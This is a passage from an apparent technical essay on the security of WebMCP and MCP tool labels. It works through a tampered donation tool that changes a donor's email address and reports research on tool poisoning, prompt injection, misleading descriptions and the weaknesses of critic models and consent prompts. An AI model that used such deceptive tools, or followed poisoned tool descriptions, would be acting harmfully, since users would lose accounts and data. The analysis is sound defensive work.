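A frame is a page embedded in another page, often an advertisement or a payment form. The browser's same-origin policy stops code from one origin (roughly, a site's address) from reading or controlling a page from another. So an advertiser's frame on the shelter's site can't change the donor's email there, even if the user approves its tool, but it can pose as the shelter. W3C's minutes of the March meeting record Hofmann's example of an advertiser that registers a tool as "the real checkout tool". The authority objection is weak here because the advertiser has no authority over the donor's payment until the agent sends it the payment.

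Hofmann also worried about the reverse case, in which a page embeds a bank and gets the user's agent to operate the bank's tools. According to W3C's April minutes, he said the outer page wouldn't have to call the tool itself because it could use a convincing prompt injection, which he considered close to a violation of the same-origin policy. Farolino replied that an agent is an extension of the user, so the same attack exists wherever a page can trick the user into taking the same steps. His reply resembles the authority objection, but a page that might trick a person has less power than an attacker who can already take those steps, so the attacker still gains something if agents are easier to fool than people.

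The resulting design restricts both cases. According to Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation site, other websites and frames from other origins can't see or use a site's tools by default. A tool's author can give chosen origins access with the `exposedTo` option. According to the questionnaire, a frame from another origin can use WebMCP only if a permission policy allows it. The false checkout tool can therefore work only on a site that has let the advertiser's frame offer tools. If the shelter exposed an email-changing tool to a partner's origin, it would give that partner authority that the same-origin policy normally withholds.

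*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang et al., 2026) assumes that the attacker has compromised a third-party script that an honest site loads, such as an advertising kit. The attacker can then run any code on the page. The paper sets aside the usual attacks from this position, such as altering the page or copying data from it, and studies changes to the list of tools that the agent sees.

Its attacker has three objectives. The first is to make the agent call a malicious tool instead of the legitimate one. The second is to make the agent include sensitive context, intermediate results or task data in its calls. The third is to change the order of steps and redirect the flow of data while the task still appears complete.

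This attacker could already change the shelter account's email through an ordinary script, so the attempt to extract sensitive context most clearly answers the authority objection. It is also close to what Lee and colleagues measured, since they counted an attack as successful when the agent called a malicious tool and task-related data reached the attacker. They tested three language models in simulated tasks and found that labels, including read-only hints, could influence which tools the models called. The tests used a substitute for Chrome's own WebMCP implementation. They also included no user study, so they don't show whether people would have approved the calls.

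The WebMCP group has made it harder for one script to interfere with another's tools. In March, according to W3C's minutes, it dropped a function that let a script overwrite tools already registered on the same page. It also agreed that nobody should be able to unregister a tool they had not registered. A compromised script can still control the rest of the page.

The Knowledge Representation group points out that under MCP the AI platform decides which servers to trust, while any website a user visits can register WebMCP tools. An MCP server's operator has therefore passed some selection, though not necessarily a careful one. A remote operator mostly sees what the client sends, so each call can give it a good deal of new information. A local MCP server runs on the user's machine and may be able to read files without being called. The authority objection applies to a local server much as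 it does to a website.

*Known Security Issues With WebMCP* warns that malicious tools could appear after a user's initial connection. In April, Hofmann used the term "rug pull" for a tool that starts out helpful and over time poisons the surrounding page's context. When an outsider takes over an honest tool, the takeover itself gives them the tool's existing authority. The unchanged label also gets them new data and tokens, because users and agents keep treating the tool as the one they knew.

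### Whether this has happened

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) reports several critical vulnerabilities, and incidents such as data leaks, in systems that use MCP and agents. These show that such systems can be attacked or fail by accident, but a data leak need not involve a consent prompt.

Lee and colleagues ran their attacks in a laboratory, and Huang's slides and the WebMCP group's questionnaire discuss possible risks. None of these sources reports a real case in which a user approved one action and a tool deliberately performed another. That is weak evidence that no such case exists, because a victim who approved a donation and later lost the account might not connect the two. The site's log would show only an ordinary email change by a signed-in user.

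## What software can check about a tool's label

The shelter's server log records the changed email address, but the client that asked the user for approval cannot read that log. A client has to evaluate a tool using the information available on its own side of the connection, and most of that comes from the tool's author.

### What reaches the client

Before a call, a client has the tool's label and the arguments the model chose. After the call, it also has whatever the tool returned. How much it can observe during the call depends on where the tool runs.

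The client of a remote MCP server only sends requests and receives replies. The server runs on someone else's machine, so the client can't read its code or inspect the database that the code changes. The client also can't assume that the same machine will handle its next request, because the July 2026 revision of MCP dropped sessions and any server instance can now handle any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Even if a client had checked the code on one instance, nothing in the protocol would show what code produced the next reply.

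When an MCP server runs locally, the operating system can record which files the server opens and which addresses it contacts. This record can show that data left the machine, but encryption usually hides the content, and nothing on the user's machine shows what a remote server did with the data.

The browser runs a WebMCP tool's function and sends its requests, so it could in principle inspect both. In the donation example, the tampered script sends the shelter's server a request that contains the attacker's email address. A browser could detect that a tool whose only input is an amount sent an email address, although an honest tool might do the same to request a receipt. If the shelter itself were dishonest, the browser would not see even this clue, because the function could send an ordinary donation request and the shelter's server could then change the address.

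A client can do exact checks only on form. If a schema requires `amount` to be a number, a schema check can confirm that 5 is valid. The false donation tool passes because it has the same schema as the honest tool. Nearly every tool passes; *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools from 195 servers and found no fatal schema errors.

The "thank you" reply is no better as evidence, because the attacker wrote it. If the client also required a receipt number, the attacker could make one up. The client could call a second tool to read the account's current email address, but the same script may have registered that tool too, and the tool can return the old address. An ordinary client has no connection to the user's bank, so it can't check whether the payment went through.

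### What a hint is worth

A client that can't observe a tool's effect might fall back on the tool author's hints, which MCP calls annotations. *When Neither Side Confirms* quotes the current specification's rule that clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". In such documents, MUST marks a requirement and SHOULD marks a recommendation. The specification's page on tools, Model Context Protocol (2026), uses only SHOULD for keeping a person in the loop who can refuse a call.

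The rule leaves unclear what use an untrusted hint has. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this during the review of the original proposal. According to Model Context Protocol's March post, he thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client would do with a flag it knew it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers entirely. The final specification kept the hints and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

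The post suggests asking whether a proposed annotation needs trust to be useful. A read-only hint does, because a client would use it to decide whether to skip a confirmation. The post says a tool's title doesn't, since the worst outcome is a bad display name, but this underestimates the risk. In the donation example, the title "Donate to the shelter" is the main thing the user reads before clicking Allow.

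By default, an MCP client should assume that a tool without hints makes changes, may destroy data and reaches outside systems. A tool's author therefore gains nothing by omitting hints, but can gain something by marking a dangerous tool as safe. Of the 41 hosts in *When Neither Side Confirms*, one, OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, bases its prompts on these hints. It skips the prompt for a tool marked non-destructive and either read-only or closed to outside systems.

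The same study estimates what would happen if every host prompted unless a hint marked the tool as read-only or non-destructive. It paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications. By default, 60.7% of the pairs have no enforced human approval. Under the new rule, this would fall to 5.4%, all involving destructive tools whose hints mark them as safe. The true remainder is probably larger, because the study's extraction program missed many destructive tools. Adding those tools gives at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. The rule would also make applications prompt for 82.6% of the harmless tools that the program flagged, up from 32.5%.

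So even unverified hints would help against careless authors if clients were strict about missing ones. In the random registry sample, 58.8% of tools had no hints, and each server annotated either all its tools or none. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a larger July census of 98,291 tools on remote servers. Of these, 65.8% had the destructive hint, but most of those were also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Excluding one dominant publisher reduces the share of tools with this meaningless combination from 52.8% to 26.0%. Only 12.9% of all tools in the census had a destructive hint that applied, and 3.1% had one that marked them as destructive.

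The cautious default in Chrome for Developers (2026) is to assume that a WebMCP tool changes state unless its description or read-only hint indicates otherwise. Chrome lists this default among its deterministic guardrails, which work the same way every time. The client may apply the rule consistently, but the exception relies on the tool author's own claim.

In the donation attack, an attacker could fill in every hint truthfully and still deceive the user, because hints sort actions into a few broad classes, and the promised action and the real one can belong to the same class. A tool that makes a donation and one that changes an email address are both consequential, and neither is read-only.

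### The W3C debates about hints

In May 2026, the WebMCP group debated which classes to use. Johann Hofmann saw a case for "reversible" and for adopting whatever the MCP specification uses, but he doubted that "destructive" in its narrowest sense had enough uses. Victor Huang explained that "destructive" came from an older scheme that divides operations into create, read, update and delete. He suggested adding it along with some counterpart to MCP's open-world hint. He thought the hint made little sense unchanged on the web, where everything is open.

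Dominic Farolino proposed declaring the need for user interaction in a tool's registration instead of its code, so that the browser could see it in advance. Benjamin VanderSloot liked the related idea that a read-only hint should imply no user interaction. Huang was wary of pushing developers toward `requestUserInteraction`, because a user may already have settled the matter with the agent. Hofmann also wanted simpler agents, from developers without a large company's resources, to be able to comply. The W3C minutes of this discussion record no proposal for checking whether a site's hints are true.

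That problem had come up six months earlier, in a session about agents that browse ordinary pages, where a site might flag sensitive content. In the minutes, W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), a participant with the chat name mnot argued that such hints help defenders more than attackers. An attacker needs only one sensitive item and will find it without help, while a defender has to protect them all. Another, dveditz, objected that a browser can't tell honest hints on a legitimate site from malicious hints on an illegitimate one.

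According to mnot, this was not a problem for hints that steer agents away from something. dveditz countered with the example of a shop that marks its real price as unsafe for agents and offers them a "safe" button that charges more.

For tools, this suggests treating warnings and reassurances differently. A false warning usually adds an unnecessary prompt, whereas a false reassurance can remove a necessary one. A client can therefore accept warnings from anybody, but reassurances only from authors it has some other reason to trust. This isn't completely safe, as the shop example shows. A charity could put a warning on its single donation and none on its monthly one, so that an agent trying to avoid prompts would choose the monthly donation.

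### A second model that reviews the call

A language model can make finer comparisons than hints allow. Chrome for Developers recommends considering a critic, a second model that checks whether a planned call's tool name and arguments fit the user's request. The critic typically doesn't receive the untrusted content that may have misled the first model.

This can work well against prompt injection. Suppose a comment on the shelter's page contains planted instructions, and the agent responds by preparing a call to an accurately labeled tool named `update_email`. The critic's input includes the request to give $5 and the call to change an email address, but not the comment, so the mismatch is easy to detect. A critic can also limit the personal data in a call. If the shelter's donation tool asks for the donor's income, the critic can flag this as unnecessary for a $5 gift.

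In the donation attack, the critic receives "give the shelter five dollars", the name `donate` and the amount 5. These match, so even a critic that never makes a mistake would approve the call. Keeping untrusted content away from the critic doesn't help, because the tool's name is untrusted content too. Adding the tool's description wouldn't help either, because the same author wrote it. An understatement also passes, since a monthly donation tool can also be named `donate` and take an amount of 5.

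At the November session, a participant listed as mt_hates_irc doubted that a supervising agent would solve a related problem with shopping. Any limit a user sets on purchases still allows some the user wouldn't want, such as a product at a slightly inflated price. A sales trick fools only some people, but a shared agent could make the same mistake for everyone who uses it. A widely used critic would have the same weakness, because a misleading label that passes once is likely to pass again for other users.

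A critic that runs before the call also can't test the intent against the results, as the separate layer that Jones proposed would. The client lacks the evidence from the shelter's database that this test would require.

### Experiments with misleading labels

The agent's main model also reads the label when it chooses a tool, so a misleading label can do damage before a critic or a consent prompt is involved. Lee and colleagues measured this in four simulated tasks: searching a knowledge base, preparing a sales report, checking out of an online shop and updating a graphics driver. They used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as agents, and counted an attack as successful only if task data reached the attacker.

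| What the attacker changed | Successful attacks | Original task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a legitimate tool (two methods) | 94% and 100% | 18% and 17% |
| Added a tool whose description presents it as a required step | 59% | 81% |
| Put a similar instruction in a very long description | 36% | 85% |
| Added a tool marked read-only, with a mild description | 6% | 83% |
| Added a tool with a neutral name and description | 0% | 81% |

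Replacing a tool nearly always worked, but it tended to break the task, which a user might notice. Misleading descriptions worked less often and usually left the task intact. Claude Opus 4.6 never called the tool with the very long description in 40 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called it 72% of the time. The required-step description succeeded 59% of the time on average against newer models, compared with 74% against two older ones. Newer models did little better against replacement, where the false tool takes the real tool's name and the model has no real version to choose instead.

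The paper's results for the read-only hint conflict. The hint succeeded in 6% of runs in the main series, but in 87% in a separate test that varied one part of the label at a time. In that test, the malicious tool had a name suggesting an official business process, and Lee and colleagues report that such a name can attract calls by itself. The neutral comparison tool had a different name, so the test can't separate the hint's effect from the name's. Every single-model figure in the test is also a multiple of 20%, which suggests very few runs. The experiments provide stronger evidence that descriptions and names influence models than that a read-only hint does.

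Lee and colleagues then tried two defenses that don't require anyone to judge the label. One rejected a second tool with the same name from a different origin, and the other restricted which arguments third-party tools could receive. The attack success rate fell to 0% in all five main conditions, even though the agents still called the target tool in most attempts. But the test setup simulated the origin checks outside the browser. In a real browser, a script that the shelter loads from its fundraising supplier normally runs under the shelter's own origin, so the browser would need another way to distinguish the supplier's script from the shelter's own.

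### How often descriptions and code disagree

Researchers with access to a tool's source code can compare its label with what the code does, which a client usually can't. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for 10,240 MCP servers in *Don't believe everything you read*. Their program traces which functions call one another. A language model then summarizes what the code does and what the server's documentation describes, and the program measures how well the two summaries match. In 1,393 servers (about 14%), less than 80% of the functionality matched.

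The figure is a poor estimate of how common false tool labels are. Li and colleagues report no error rate for their program, and they compared the code with README files and manifests, which an agent may never see. In one of their examples, a trading server's documentation omits the functions `submit_order` and `cancel_order`, but an agent that connects to the server could still find a tool with a clear name and description. Another server's documentation promises read-only access to GitHub, while its code includes an `updateUser` function that changes user information. This is closer to the donation example, but the function's presence doesn't show that a harmless-looking tool calls it.

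*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* examined the descriptions that agents receive. Its program, DCIChecker, extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. For each tool, it collects the main function, the project's own helper functions up to three calls deep, and any calls to sensitive system features. It then asks a Claude model whether the description and the code are consistent, and separately whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers contradict each other, it uses a third prompt to have the model decide.

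The third prompt matters because the wording of the question strongly affected the result. In a hand-checked sample, asking only about consistency found 47% of the mismatches. Asking only about inconsistency found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged had no mismatch.

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools as inconsistent, or 9.93% of all tools extracted and 11.2% of the 17,030 that had a usable description and code. Flagged tools appeared on 35% of servers. To measure errors, the researchers hand-labeled 200 flagged tools and 200 that the program had classified as consistent. They found 8 false alarms and 5 misses, and report 96% precision (the share of flagged tools that are inconsistent) and 97% recall (the share of inconsistent tools that are flagged).

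The recall figure is too high for real use, because consistent tools are far more common outside this balanced sample. Five misses in 200 is a rate of 2.5%. If that rate holds for the roughly 15,100 tools that the program passed, it missed about 380 mismatches and its recall is nearer 83%. About 13% of the tools examined would then be mismatched. These corrections are rough because they extrapolate from only five misses.

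Many of these mismatches do not involve a hidden effect. The largest group, 35.4%, consists of tools that do less than described. Undeclared side effects are the main problem in 24.8% of cases, or about 470 tools. Some of the other mismatches also matter for consent. For example, one tool is described as requiring the user's explicit approval before it submits each order to a cryptocurrency exchange, but its code submits orders directly. A client that relied on this description might omit its own approval prompt.

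Neither study can distinguish malice from carelessness. Li and colleagues treat a feature missing from the documentation as possible concealment, but a developer may simply have forgotten to update the README. The DCIChecker study counts mismatches regardless of intent. It found that 8.27% of servers accounted for 60.3% of the cases, often repeating the same kind of error, and it suggests shared templates and habits as one explanation. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found 3,449 cases across 10,831 servers in which a parameter's description didn't fit the schema or the code. It attributes these to developers who write the code first and treat the description as an afterthought.

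Carelessness on this scale makes a dishonest author's wrong description harder to notice. It also makes automatic blocking disruptive, because a registry that rejected every server with an inconsistent tool would turn away about a third of the Python servers in the DCIChecker study.

### Code review, test runs and registries

A registry, a company or a careful user can still review a tool before anyone relies on it. In the donation example, a reviewer who read the tampered function would see that it sends a request to change an email address instead of making a payment.

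A reviewer who can read a tool's code still has to decide what counts as serious. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, two language models read the code behind 366 tools and agreed on whether the tool was destructive in 89% of cases. Two people then labeled a sample of 60 tools. They disagreed with the models on 5 of the 56 tools they felt sure about. In all five cases, the models had labeled the tool's action destructive, while the people judged it reversible or harmless.

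General security scanners are a weak substitute for this kind of reading. On 197 real mismatches, the best of four existing scanners flagged 50, while DCIChecker found 192. The comparison favors DCIChecker because it had detected most of the 197 in the first place. Still, the scanners' low scores are unsurprising, because they look for dangerous code, and code that changes an email address is dangerous only if the label describes something else.

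Another approach is to run the tool in a sandbox and record what it does. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) compared such test runs with an automated code scan on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The scanner detected both Python servers but missed all seven JavaScript servers, which it couldn't parse properly. The test runs identified all seven. This shows that running a program can reveal behavior that a limited scanner misses, though the servers had security flaws rather than false labels.

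For the donation tool, a tester could create an account at the shelter, donate $5 and then check the account settings. This would reveal the changed email address, but not a second charge a month later, or an effect that occurs only for donors with a saved card, unless the test account has one too. The client also can't confirm that a remote server still runs the same code when a real donor uses the tool.

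Registries could check labels once for many users. The DCIChecker study recommends that registries require evidence of consistency, show users the result and reject clear mismatches. *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems*, a blog post by the software vendor Stacklok, argues that clients could treat hints as verified if a registry checked them against source code. This would give MCP's exception for "trusted servers" a firmer basis than somebody having installed the server.

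The share of servers with substantial mismatches varies by registry. In Li and colleagues' data, it was 11% at one marketplace and 22% at another. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) looked for vulnerable servers in four registries and reports rates from 1.2% to 4.44%. The lowest rate may reflect better vetting at that registry, but the comparison is rough because the paper divides the number of vulnerable servers by the number of extracted tools. The rates also don't measure label mismatches directly, since a vulnerable server can have an accurate label.

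WebMCP has no registry that every tool must pass through, because pages supply their tools when the user visits. The W3C's privacy and security reviews examine the specification, not the tools on any particular site. Those reviews were still in progress, according to the W3C's August minutes.

### What a signature adds

Reviewing a tool helps little if its author can change it afterward. A digital signature can keep such a change from going unnoticed. The author's software computes a short fingerprint of the tool's code and label, then signs it with a private key that only the author should have. The client checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the code or label has changed since the signing.

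This would help against the attacker who tampered with the supplier's script, unless the attacker also had the supplier's key. Browsers already support a simpler version, called Subresource Integrity, in which a page lists a script's fingerprint and the browser refuses to run a file that doesn't match. If the shelter had listed the original script's fingerprint, the tampered one would not have run. But the shelter would have to update the fingerprint whenever the supplier released a new version.

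A tool's description can be false even if its signature is valid. A dishonest shelter could attach the description "Donate to the shelter" to code that changes an email address, then sign both. The signature check would correctly succeed, because the shelter did publish exactly that tool. The signature would make it harder for the shelter to deny responsibility later, and a registry could ban the key. But a ban would do little to stop the same people if they could register a new key under another name.

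A reviewer can also sign a tool to state that its label matches its code. The client then relies on the reviewer's care instead of the author's honesty. The signature covers only the version of the code that the reviewer read, so this works best for tools that run on the user's machine, where the client can compare the code with the signed fingerprint before running it. If the tool runs on a remote server, the client can't tell whether the server runs the signed version.

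## What a person's approval can establish

A client can't see inside the shelter's database, and a valid signature shows only who published the `donate` tool, so the user who clicks Allow is the last check before the tool runs. Designers of agents rely heavily on this check. The framework *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) calls for a preview, a confirmation or an explicit approval before most high-impact actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks before it runs commands or changes files in order to keep users safe. But the same post reports that repeated approvals lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

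### The five premises of human approval

For approval to protect the user, five things have to be true:

1. The client shows a prompt before every consequential action.
2. The prompt describes the action accurately.
3. The person reads the prompt and understands it.
4. The person refuses actions that would harm them.
5. The call that runs is the call the person approved.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. For example, *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who grants "Always Allow" to a file-search tool while the agent is looking for prices in a sales folder. The agent later uses the same tool to search the user's whole home directory, and the client doesn't ask again.

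A label mismatch makes the prompt inaccurate, but in the donation example every other premise holds. The client requested approval. The user read the prompt, understood it and would have refused a change to their email address. The client then ran exactly the call it had displayed, with the same tool and amount. The user lost the account despite doing everything the prompt's designers could expect of them.

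### Why careful reading doesn't help

Compare the shelter's honest tool with the tampered one. After the same request, both produce a prompt with the title "Donate to the shelter" and the line `amount: 5`. Call the two prompts *p_honest* and *p_false*, and let *D(p)* be the chance that a particular person approves prompt *p* when they have nothing else to go on. Then

*p_honest = p_false, so D(p_honest) = D(p_false)*

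The person approves both tools equally often, whether they are a careless user who approves nearly everything or a security expert. Training can replace one function *D* with another, but the new one also gives the same answer for both tools.

The same reasoning shows what a reader can learn. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 tools showing this prompt is false, a number chosen only for illustration. Let *c* stand for everything that a careful reader notices in the prompt. By Bayes' rule,

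*odds of a false tool after reading = odds before × P(c | false) / P(c | honest)*

The two prompts contain the same text, so the fraction equals 1. Reading the prompt carefully therefore leaves the odds at 1 to 999.

General suspicion blocks many honest requests for each attack it stops. If a million people see the prompt, 1,000 of them face a false tool. If a warning campaign makes people nervous enough to refuse half of all the prompts at random, they save 500 accounts but turn down 499,500 honest donations, or 999 for every account saved.

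Users can do better with information from outside the prompt. Suppose 900,000 of the million prompts come from sites with a long record, and 100 of these are false. The other 100,000 come from unknown sites, and 900 of these are false. If users refuse every prompt from an unknown site, whatever its wording, and accept the rest, they avoid 90% of the false tools and give up about 110 honest donations for each account saved.

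But the outside information has to concern the right party. In the donation example, an attacker tampered with a script from the shelter's fundraising supplier. The shelter's good reputation is little evidence that the script is safe, so checking the shelter's history would reassure a user without reducing the risk.

The argument applies only when the honest and malicious prompts are identical. A client could make them differ by writing its prompt from the action instead of the label. They would also differ if the attacker misspelled the charity's name, which a careful reader could notice. But an attacker who controls the label can copy the honest label word for word, and has good reason to do so.

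### The cues that people use

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 63.6% said they check a request more carefully when it is unexpected, and 67.3% said they are less likely to grant one that doesn't fit the task. Nearly all (98.1%) were more comfortable granting read-only access, and 57.0% were more likely to agree when they trusted the tool or its vendor.

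These habits are sensible, and most help against an agent that strays from its task, but they work badly against a copied label. The false donation prompt appears when the user expects it, fits the task exactly and specifies a small, clearly limited amount. A false read-only hint would exploit the most common habit. Trust in the vendor is the only one of these cues that comes from outside the prompt, and it helps only if the vendor controls the code.

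One interviewee described approving an action and then seeing the agent do something other than what they expected. Of the full survey sample, 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents were taking the actions they claimed.

### How often people approve

Many people also don't read carefully, and this weakness would remain even if every label were true.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably routine and deserve approval, so the figure doesn't show that users approve dangerous commands. The comparison with plans is more informative, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A user might reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous, but they have at least formed an opinion about it.

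Users also reduce the number of prompts they see. Anthropic reports that 62% have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, including a few of those 80, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine and quotes the command exactly, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

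People's own accounts of their reading are more favorable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share who have become less careful is probably higher, since *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a study of 12 people that users often don't notice lapses in their oversight.

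Anthropic has responded by having Claude Code ask users for approval less often. From August 14, new sessions on several paid plans use a model that reviews each call and blocks those it considers risky, without prompting the user. If the model reads a false label, it has the same problem as a person would, for the reasons given in the previous section.

### How well people spot a visible danger

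To justify the change, Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Each worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make each swap, so testers who saw the command late may have differed from the others in other ways. The testers also knew they were being evaluated and had no project of their own at risk, which may have made them more relaxed than at work. Anthropic also had an interest in defending its product. These limitations probably don't fully explain a result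 this low.

The prompt in the experiment showed a dangerous command, so a tester who read it had all the information needed to refuse. Nothing dangerous ran. This is the reverse of a label mismatch attack, so the experiment can't measure one.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, each described plainly and accurately. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. They approved one of the seven, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, 88.2% of the time, presumably because it seemed helpful. Without that call, the approval rate falls to about 32%.

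These participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, though the comparison is rough. They saw only 18 prompts, written in everyday language, and judging those prompts was their only task. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

Older research on phones also found that few users paid attention to permissions. In 2011, Android showed a list of permissions before a user installed an app, and an app couldn't use a protected resource without the matching permission. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. The list was also incomplete, because any app could view or edit the photo library without a permission. The researchers discovered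 this only after writing their quiz.

### More information in the prompt

Even an attentive reader needs the relevant facts to judge a request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless but break a rule the user has set, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one example, a user says that an outside auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the agent put forbidden data in the file in an earlier step.

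The study divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four versions of the prompt. Each person judged six unsafe and six harmless requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The same, with the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
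| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The final rearrangement may also have helped. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points in its favor, but the 95% interval ran from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better.

All the facts displayed in the user study were true, and Hossain and colleagues state this assumption. The column for unsafe requests therefore shows how well people use accurate information. The 24.2% figure does not measure the share of users whom a false donation prompt would deceive.

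The column for harmless requests gives a better estimate of how often people would approve a mislabeled call. A copied label makes a harmful call look like a harmless one, so by the identical-prompt argument, people would approve both equally often. People in this study approved 86% to 92% of harmless requests. In Yan's study, people who decided on every action approved about 94% of those the task required. A better interface or a more diligent user lowers the approval rate for visibly unsafe requests, but the rate for requests that look harmless stays high, as it should, because most of them are labeled accurately.

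### When the agent itself presents false information

None of these studies showed people a false description of a harmful action. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) came closer by studying what people notice when an attacker has compromised their agent. Each of the 303 participants completed three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. The researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual.

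With only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% said yes or were unsure. When a dialog interrupted the task at a suspicious output, the figure rose to 25.0%. Fewer could describe what had happened (2.7% with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the dialog). The paper gives two sets of group sizes for the three kinds of warning it tested, so the exact differences between the warnings are somewhat uncertain.

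In one task, an attacker had changed the description of a travel tool so that the agent inflated a competitor's price, and the user then chose a trip from the manipulated results. With the disclaimer, 7.9% of users noticed something wrong, and the interrupting dialog raised this only to 15%. In a task that required a web search, the dialog raised the rate from 9.8% to 50%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A user can quickly look up a search result but has to work harder to verify a travel itinerary.

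That explanation is consistent with the identical-prompt argument. An interruption helps more when it sends people to a nearby source of information outside the agent's display. A donor who pauses over "Donate to the shelter" has nothing obvious to look up. However, participants who saw the stronger warnings but missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterward, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-protected system.

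The study measured awareness, and nobody in it approved or refused a labeled tool call. It supports the claim that people rarely notice that a display is false, but it gives no approval rate for this attack.

### Whether the user consented to the email change

The user clicked Allow, and the email address changed. Did the user consent to the change?

Philosophers usually treat consent as a way of giving permission or waiving a right, as Ichikawa (2022) explains in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*. Consenting to one act doesn't permit every other act, so philosophers also ask about the scope of consent, meaning which acts a given consent permits. In the encyclopedia entry *Consent*, Dougherty (2021) lists scope among the main questions in the field.

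Philosophers disagree about what consent consists of. Some hold that it is a state of mind, an intention to permit something. Others require successful communication with the person who receives the permission, or an outward expression of the consenting person's will. On each view, the user in the donation case consented to a $5 gift but not to anything involving their email address. They intended to permit the gift, communicated agreement to it and clicked a button below text about it, and nothing they thought or did referred to an email address.

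There is a separate debate about when deception invalidates consent. Much of it concerns sex, but some of the principles are general. *Consent and deception*, a discussion of Dougherty's work, says his position implies that consent is invalid if the person was deceived about any deal-breaker, meaning a fact that would have changed their decision. It objects that this is too strict, because deception plays an important part in smoothing social relations, and that some deceptions are more serious than others.

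This disagreement would matter if the shelter had lied about its reasons. Suppose it says the $5 will buy dog food but spends it on the electricity bill, and a donor would have refused had they known. On the strict view, the donor didn't validly consent to the payment. On the more lenient view, the lie may be wrong without undoing the consent.

Whoever is right, the donor did not consent to the email change. *Not What I Agreed To* proposes asking what act the person agreed to, instead of starting with an agreed act and asking whether a lie cancels the agreement. The donor agreed only to a donation, so there was no consent to a new email address for the deception to cancel.

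This approach also separates kinds of mismatch. If a tool donates $5 and also changes the address, the user's consent can still cover the donation, but it doesn't cover the address change. If the tool charges $5 every month after a prompt about a single gift, the user permitted only the first payment. The case is a little less clear when the donation goes to the attacker, because the user did permit a $5 charge. But they permitted a gift to the shelter, and most people would regard the recipient as part of what they agreed to.

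### The argument that users accept the risk

Someone could reply that users who choose to run an agent know that software fails and is sometimes deceptive, and accept the occasional bad outcome for the convenience. Some users make this choice openly, like those who switched off their prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them.

The argument has some force in deciding who should bear a loss. A person who disables every safeguard and then asks the client's developer for compensation has a weaker claim than one who left the safeguards on. But accepting a risk is different from permitting the act that causes the harm. Someone who leaves a bicycle unlocked outside a shop accepts a risk of theft, but taking the bicycle is still theft. Similarly, a dishonest tool author can't treat the victim's willingness to take risks as permission.

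The argument is also weaker on the web, where the user picks a site and an agent but not the tool, and may not know the tool exists until the prompt appears.

Careless reading doesn't change the answer either. A user who clicks Allow without reading the prompt can fairly be held to its text, as people are often held to documents they sign unread, but this prompt described only a $5 donation by the user.

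### What an approval log proves

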